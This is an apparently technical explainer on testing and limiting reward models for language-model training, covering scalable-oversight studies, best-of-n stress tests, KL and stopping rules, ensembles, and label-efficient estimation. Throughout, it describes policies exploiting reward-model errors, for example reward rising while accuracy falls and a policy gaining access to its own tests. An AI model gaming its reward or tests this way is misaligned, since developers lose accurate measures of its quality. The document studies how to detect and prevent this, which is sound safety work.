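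*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on easy, medium and hard problems. One policy scored 88.4% on HumanEval before this training. A reward for correct formatting raised the score to 91.5% when the training problems were easy, but had no effect when they were hard. A reward based on running the code gave 90.2% after easy training and 91.5% after hard training. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of 3 points is about five problems. The result fits the idea that superficial rewards lose their value on hard tasks, but does not establish it.

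Yano and colleagues also estimate n* without any labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the reward model's scores and assume that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers. A tester can make this estimate on the hidden tasks and compare it with the real peak after revealing the answers. The method can't detect a reward model that systematically prefers wrong answers, because it would count those answers as right.

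### Non-experts as judges and experts as the truth

Some researchers hold back the correct answers by using judges who don't know enough to find them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a version called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another, then try to help the less capable group match the more capable group's judgements. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed keeping the experts and their data entirely out of training. A commenter suggested creating non-experts by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts.

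To test a reward model this way, a developer trains it on the non-experts' labels and scores it against the experts' answers. Comparing it with a second reward model trained on expert labels shows how much better it could have been. The most informative cases are answers that the non-experts misjudged. If the reward model repeats their mistakes on new answers, it has probably learned to predict their approval instead of correctness.

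Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the full procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it performs the task well, and experts evaluate the result only after that. The researchers then revise the method and repeat the process, aiming for a method that succeeds on the first attempt without experts.

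Their own experiment was simpler and tested people, not a reward model. Participants could question a chatbot while answering specialized exam questions or questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
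| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot helped the participants a great deal, but they still performed well below the experts. On the exam questions where their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels could learn the participants' mistakes, and filtering the labels by confidence would not remove them.

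The table is based on 100 questions per condition and four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually able participant from each group. They also revealed the right answer after each question. This probably taught the participants little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. But they acknowledge that revealing the answers removed a central difficulty, deciding without feedback when a method is reliable enough to use.

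Recent studies have kept the basic design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a language model in writing software requirements, and an expert who took no part evaluates the document. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a weaker judge consults two stronger advisers, who either debate or try to settle their disagreement together. The study compares both methods with an unaided judge and with one who reads two independent arguments, to separate the benefit of discussion from that of extra advice. But it uses only questions on which the advisers first disagree, so it excludes mistakes they share from the start.

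The results also depend on the kind of help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser than with two debaters. The adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time, and human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they know is usually right, and concludes that giving them useful help is not trivial.

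### Other sources of truth on hard tasks

When hard tasks have no complete answer key, a tester may still be able to get part of the truth, or get it later.

| Source | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that become known later | Errors on questions that were open when the model scored them | Errors on questions that nobody ever settles |
| Consistency between related answers | Judgements that can't all be right | A mistake repeated consistently |
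| Planted errors | Failure to notice a known kind of mistake | Kinds of mistake that nobody planted |
| Machine-checked proofs | Any invalid step in a formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended question |
| Answers that experts can rule out | The overall error rate | Which of the remaining answers is right |

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests taking the held-back answers from research completed after a model's training data ended. The reward model scores several possible conclusions, and the tester compares the scores with what the researchers found. Neither the policy nor the reward model should have access to the web during the test. The published finding may be wrong, particularly in fields where results often fail to replicate.

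Consistency checks need no known answers. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study looked for contradictions by asking the chatbot about each option as a separate true-or-false question. A tester can also give a reward model pairs of contradictory answers. If it accepts both answers in 30 of 200 pairs, at least 30 of its 400 judgements are wrong, and the true number may be far higher.

Disagreement between two checkers can show which answers experts should check. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which a rule-based program and the language model o3 gave opposite verdicts. Measured against human labels, o3 was right on 94% of these answers. Checking only disagreements is efficient because one of the two checkers must be wrong each time, but it misses every answer that both get wrong.

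*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a way to test a checker with planted errors. The tester independently verifies a reference solution, introduces one known mistake, and compares the checker's responses with and without an instruction to look for errors. The tester then confirms the location of the mistake by quoting the text and recalculating the numbers. A reward model that gives only a score can't point to the mistake, but it should score the damaged solution below the original.

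High detection rates for planted errors probably overstate how many natural errors would be caught, because deliberate errors tend to be easier to spot, as in the Factuality part of RewardBench 2. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones. They propose a harder test in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

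Machine-checked proofs can supply labels for mathematics that few people could check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that accurate checkers that take few resources to run and resist optimization exist only in formal areas, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. Even there, someone has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

Experts who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out one of the options. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such labels when a task is beyond any single expert. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When a reward model scores a wrong option highest, that option will be the excluded one a third of the time. If the model scores the excluded option highest on 10% of the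 questions, its error rate is about 30%. At that error rate, this method needs nearly four times as many questions as one that uses correct answers to get the same margin of error. The estimated error rate here will also be too low if experts tend to exclude the most obviously wrong option.

### When nobody can check the task

Even the hardest hidden tasks have answers that someone can check, and whatever makes them checkable may also make them easier to judge. The multiple-choice experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues gives an example from problem solving. o3 and Qwen3-235B both scored 69% when given the answer options, but o3 scored 63% and Qwen3-235B 56% without them. Their equal multiple-choice scores did not predict how they would compare without the options, and the researchers could discover this only because they knew the answers in both cases.

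Bowkis and colleagues point out that generalization can't be measured directly if nobody can evaluate performance on the intended task. They see two ways forward: understanding generalization well enough to predict it, or finding better ways to evaluate the task. Until one of these succeeds, a tester can make the hidden tasks more like the intended ones, for example by removing answer options and including open-ended work that only specialists can judge. The size of the remaining difference is unknown, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

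## Deciding how far to trust the reward model and checking it in use

A reward model that fails one check may still be good enough for a less demanding use, so the developer can decide separately whether to use it to filter data, pick among a few answers, pick among many, or train a policy.

### What each use requires

Filtering means dropping low-scoring examples from a data set. The reward model should be accurate on typical examples in every category and should beat a crude baseline such as length. A bad filter often removes good examples of one kind, such as correct answers in an unusual format, so the developer should label a random sample of the discarded examples as well as the kept ones. The requirements also depend on how strict the filter is. Keeping the top half of a policy's answers corresponds to a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while keeping the top 1% corresponds to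 log 100, or 4.6 nats, about the same as picking the best of 270. A reward model used to filter that strictly has to meet the requirements for picking among many answers.

When a reward model will pick among a few answers, say up to 16, the main check is best-of-k correctness, or how often its top-scored answer out of k is correct. This is measured with k set to the number of answers planned for use, separately at each difficulty level, on answers from the policy in use. If the reward model fails, the answers it picks are no better than random ones, though this may happen only on hard tasks.

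Using the reward model to pick among hundreds of answers also requires the best-of-n stress test, run well past the planned n. The model fails the test if the true reward peaks too early, and the winning answers may then share an odd feature, such as being very long.

Training a policy on the reward model requires all these checks, enough variance in the scores of the policy's own answers, and several trial runs with the reward model frozen. In a simulator, the developer can also compute a reward distance. If a trial run fails, a flat reward-model score suggests that the signal is weak, while a rising score suggests that the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors.

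The numbers in the following table are all invented for illustration. The reward model scores a chatbot's answers to technical support questions, and experts can check the answers to all but the most difficult questions. The true reward runs from 0 to 1. The developer set the requirements before seeing the results. A result meets its requirement only if the less favourable end of its margin of error does.

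| Proposed use | Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the worst half of the training examples | At least 75% pairwise accuracy in every category | 81% ± 4 in the weakest category | Allow, and label 100 discarded examples per batch |
| Pick the best of 8 | True reward at least 0.03 above a random pick at every level | Gain of 0.06 ± 0.02 at the hardest level | Allow |
| Pick the best of 256 | True reward still rising at n = 1,000 | Peak near n = 100 overall and n = 30 at the hardest level | Refuse, and cap n at 16 |
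| Train a policy for 1,000 steps | True reward rises throughout three trial runs | It falls after about 400 steps in two of the three | Allow 200 steps, with a check every 50 |
| Any use on questions experts can't check | Evidence from comparable questions | None | Refuse |

### Caps and stopping rules

The cap on n should be well below the peak in the stress test, because the peak's location is uncertain and raising n the rest of the way to the peak usually adds little. Training the reward model on more comparisons may justify a higher cap, but only after another stress test.

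For training, the developer can cap the KL divergence by stopping once the divergence reaches a limit taken from earlier runs. The cap applies to an average over prompts, which can hide large changes on some of them. An average of 5 nats could mean 5 nats on every prompt, or 50 nats on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The developer should therefore also read answers to the prompts where the policy has changed most.

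A more direct rule is to stop when the sampled true reward stops rising. Suppose the developer labels the policy's answers to the same 200 prompts at every check, and the change in true reward per prompt has a standard deviation of 0.4. The margin of error for the average change is about 0.06. If the true reward falls by 0.01 between checks, the developer will need about six checks to distinguish the decline from chance. Stopping after two checks without a rise is safer than waiting for a clear fall. The developer can then return to the best saved version and score it on new prompts, since the best of several noisy results is probably too high.

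*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives examples of both problems. In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when Verma used 500. Programs calculated the rewards in these runs, so a developer needs independent checks even without a learned reward model.

*EvalStop* (2026) automates this kind of stopping on platforms that train many models at once. It monitors scores on separate evaluations instead of the reward. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were exploiting the reward, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. Two simpler detectors, one using a fixed stopping point and the other a plateau in the training loss, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught about half as many bad ones. *EvalStop* has not yet been validated on records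 of real training, where the evaluations may be noisier.

An older result provides a guarantee without any labels during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the ICLR 2024 machine learning conference, measure the angle between the reward model and the true reward after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies. An angle of 0° means that both rank all policies alike, and 180° means that their rankings are opposite. If the developer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop when

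$$\frac{\text{gain in the reward model's return}}{\text{change in behaviour}} < \sin\theta \times \text{largest possible rate of gain}$$

Here behaviour means how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. With θ = 30°, training stops when the rate of gain falls below half the maximum. A low rate means that behaviour is changing mostly in directions that barely affect the reward model's score. If training continued past the stopping point, the policy would do worse on at least one possible true reward within the angle θ. If the rate of gain declines steadily, as it approximately should in most training methods, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward along the training path.

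Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and stopping early could not have helped in the rest. The rule always prevented the fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was generally smaller when θ was small, so the rule loses less reward when the reward model is more accurate.

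If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the policy may do as badly as one trained without a stopping rule. A reward like Mirage, whose error lies where the tester rarely looks, could lead the tester to set θ too low. The method also requires an estimate of how often the policy takes each action in each state, which is impractical for a language model's answers. It is most relevant to small simulators where avoiding a fall in true reward matters more than maximizing it.

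### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 to 1.5, because of its one extreme score. The second ranks higher if the developer takes the lowest score, 1.5 to 1. It also ranks higher with a penalty of half the variance, which reduces the first answer's score from 2 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.5.

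In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared these methods using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five smaller models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, taking the lowest score and penalizing variance both prevented overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Plain averaging did not prevent it when labels were wrong. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and up to about 75% when a quarter were wrong.

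Ensembles of reward models were less effective in reinforcement learning with PPO. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble or penalizing disagreement between its models reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles can therefore allow a weaker KL penalty, but they don't remove the need for one.

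The wrong labels in this experiment were random, which is a mild kind of error. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human labels, found several kinds of reward exploitation that ensembles failed to prevent. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains the difference mathematically. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy trained on an ensemble of k models approaches the best attainable true reward at a rate of 1/√k. If the models share a bias, adding more models produces a policy trained on that bias.

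Different evaluators can share weaknesses, so agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, several language models jointly scored a policy's answers to GSM8K problems. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell.

### Penalties on unfamiliar answers

Another option is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, on which a reward model is least reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, ICLR 2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The prediction error is usually small for similar answers and large for unusual ones, so the method subtracts a multiple of it from the reward model's score when choosing an answer.

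The training needs only prompts and the policy's answers to them. Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K training questions, then tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 512 on three sets of questions. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
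| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The paper's text describes the improvement as monotonic, but the published averages fall by 1.5 points after the peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first out of 1,000, and with the penalty that answer fell to 996th.

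On the harder and less familiar questions, choosing the most typical answer worked better than using the reward model, with or without the penalty. The penalty limited the damage, but it would have been right to reject the reward model for those questions. A developer can detect such cases by including the penalty alone as a baseline.

In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8, so choosing the weight requires some known answers. Larger prediction networks predicted the activations more closely but gave lower final accuracy, perhaps because they also predicted the activations of unusual answers well. The method can't detect a wrong answer that looks typical, and it may reject an unusual answer that is better than the rest.

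### Estimating the true reward from a few labels

A developer who can label only a few of an optimized policy's answers can still estimate its true reward. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine many model scores with a few labels. The developer calculates the true reward minus the model's score for each labelled answer, and adds the average of these corrections to the model's average score on all answers:

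$$\text{estimated true reward} = \text{average model score} + \text{average correction}$$

Suppose the average score is 0.82 on 10,000 answers, and the average correction is −0.07 on 200 labelled ones. The estimated true reward is 0.82 − 0.07 = 0.75. If the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.04$$

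The 10,000 scores also have sampling error, but it is too small to change the rounded result. Scoring a million answers would therefore help much less than adding labels.

If each answer is either right or wrong, the 200 labels alone would give a margin of 0.06, and reducing it to 0.04 would take over 400 labels. The model's scores therefore save about half the labelling. They help only if the corrections vary less than the true rewards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives the model's scores an adjustable weight. This is useful for raw reward-model scores, which may be on a different scale from the true reward. With a weight of zero, the estimate uses only the labels.

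The reduction in the number of human labels needed can be modest. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined 30 human labels with a language model's judgements to evaluate search results. This cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would have achieved. In a production system at Amazon, 100 human labels were enough to identify the best of three versions, and a live experiment with customers confirmed the ranking.

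If the developer chooses the labelled answers at random from the same population as the rest, the correction is unbiased even when the model's scores are poor. Suppose the average correction is −0.02 on easy questions and −0.12 on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Labelling only easy questions would give an estimate of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The developer should also exclude answers they inspected because they looked suspicious. Questions nobody can check have no labels, so this method can't correct their scores.

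A reward model that is accurate on average can also be badly wrong in rare cases. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. The developer should separately inspect the highest-scoring and most unusual answers.

The correction applies only to the policy it was measured on. Suppose further training raises the average score from 0.82 to 0.90 but changes the correction from −0.07 to −0.20. The true reward has fallen from 0.75 to 0.70, but a developer who reuses the old correction would estimate 0.83.

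Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this can happen with real models. Fiedler measured judge quality as the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On mathematics questions, a Gemma 4 judge scored 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on another's. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, sharing labels between the two models gave a confident result in favour of the worse one. A developer can safely reuse labels from an old policy only if the judge's errors are similar on the new policy's answers, and checking this requires some new labels.

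### When to repeat the checks

Some changes make earlier results unreliable even if the reward model itself stays the same.

| Event | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new policy, including a later version from the same training run | Its mistakes, and how well its base model matches the reward model's | Random labels and best-of-n tests on its own answers, plus trial runs before further training |
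| New prompts | Subjects, languages and difficulty | Accuracy in each category on a sample of the new prompts |
| A stronger optimizer, such as a larger n, longer training or a weaker KL penalty | How rare an answer the optimizer can find | The stress test, beyond the new limit |
| New tools, such as web search or code execution | Answers may depend on evidence the reward model can't see, or the policy may gain access to its own tests | Labels on answers that use each tool, and a check of what the policy can alter |
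| A changed reward model, including a new prompt for a language-model judge | Potentially every score and error | All checks, including caps and thresholds |

Users' questions also change gradually, so the developer should label a new random sample at regular intervals. With the numbers in the worked example, the difference between two independent monthly estimates has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a fall from 0.75 to 0.71 could be due to chance. It is still a good reason to collect more labels before the next scheduled check.

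### What developers report

Two 2026 technical reports by StepFun describe how that company limits its reward models, but they don't show what other companies do. In both, StepFun separates tasks with checkable answers from open-ended ones, where a generative reward model compares each answer with a reference answer. Extra rules limit what the policy can gain from this model's mistakes. The Step 3.5 Flash report describes a penalty for excessive length and a reward of zero for invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language.

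In the same report, StepFun replaced a rule-based mathematics checker with a language model, which improved results in science and mathematics by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. StepFun also added a second model that reduces the reward model's training reward for correct verdicts reached through faulty reasoning. Over 200 training steps, this improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. These comparisons show that the changes helped the trained policy, but they don't measure how often the reward model was right. For research reports, StepFun found that the judge's middle grade, "partially satisfied", often disagreed with expert preferences, so it converted the three grades into two.

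StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that processes images and text. To select checkable training questions, StepFun had a language model check each question four times and kept only those with unanimous results. Like the agreement filter in RewardBench 2, this filter misses repeated mistakes and probably removes difficult questions.

Training ran for 600 iterations on checkable tasks, then 300 on open-ended ones. The report's account of the open-ended stage doesn't explain why it stopped at 300. The reward-system sections of the two reports also omit the reward model's held-out accuracy, its agreement with people as the policy changed, and any point at which true quality began to fall. StepFun may have measured these internally, but without them an outside reader can't tell how close the training came to overoptimization.
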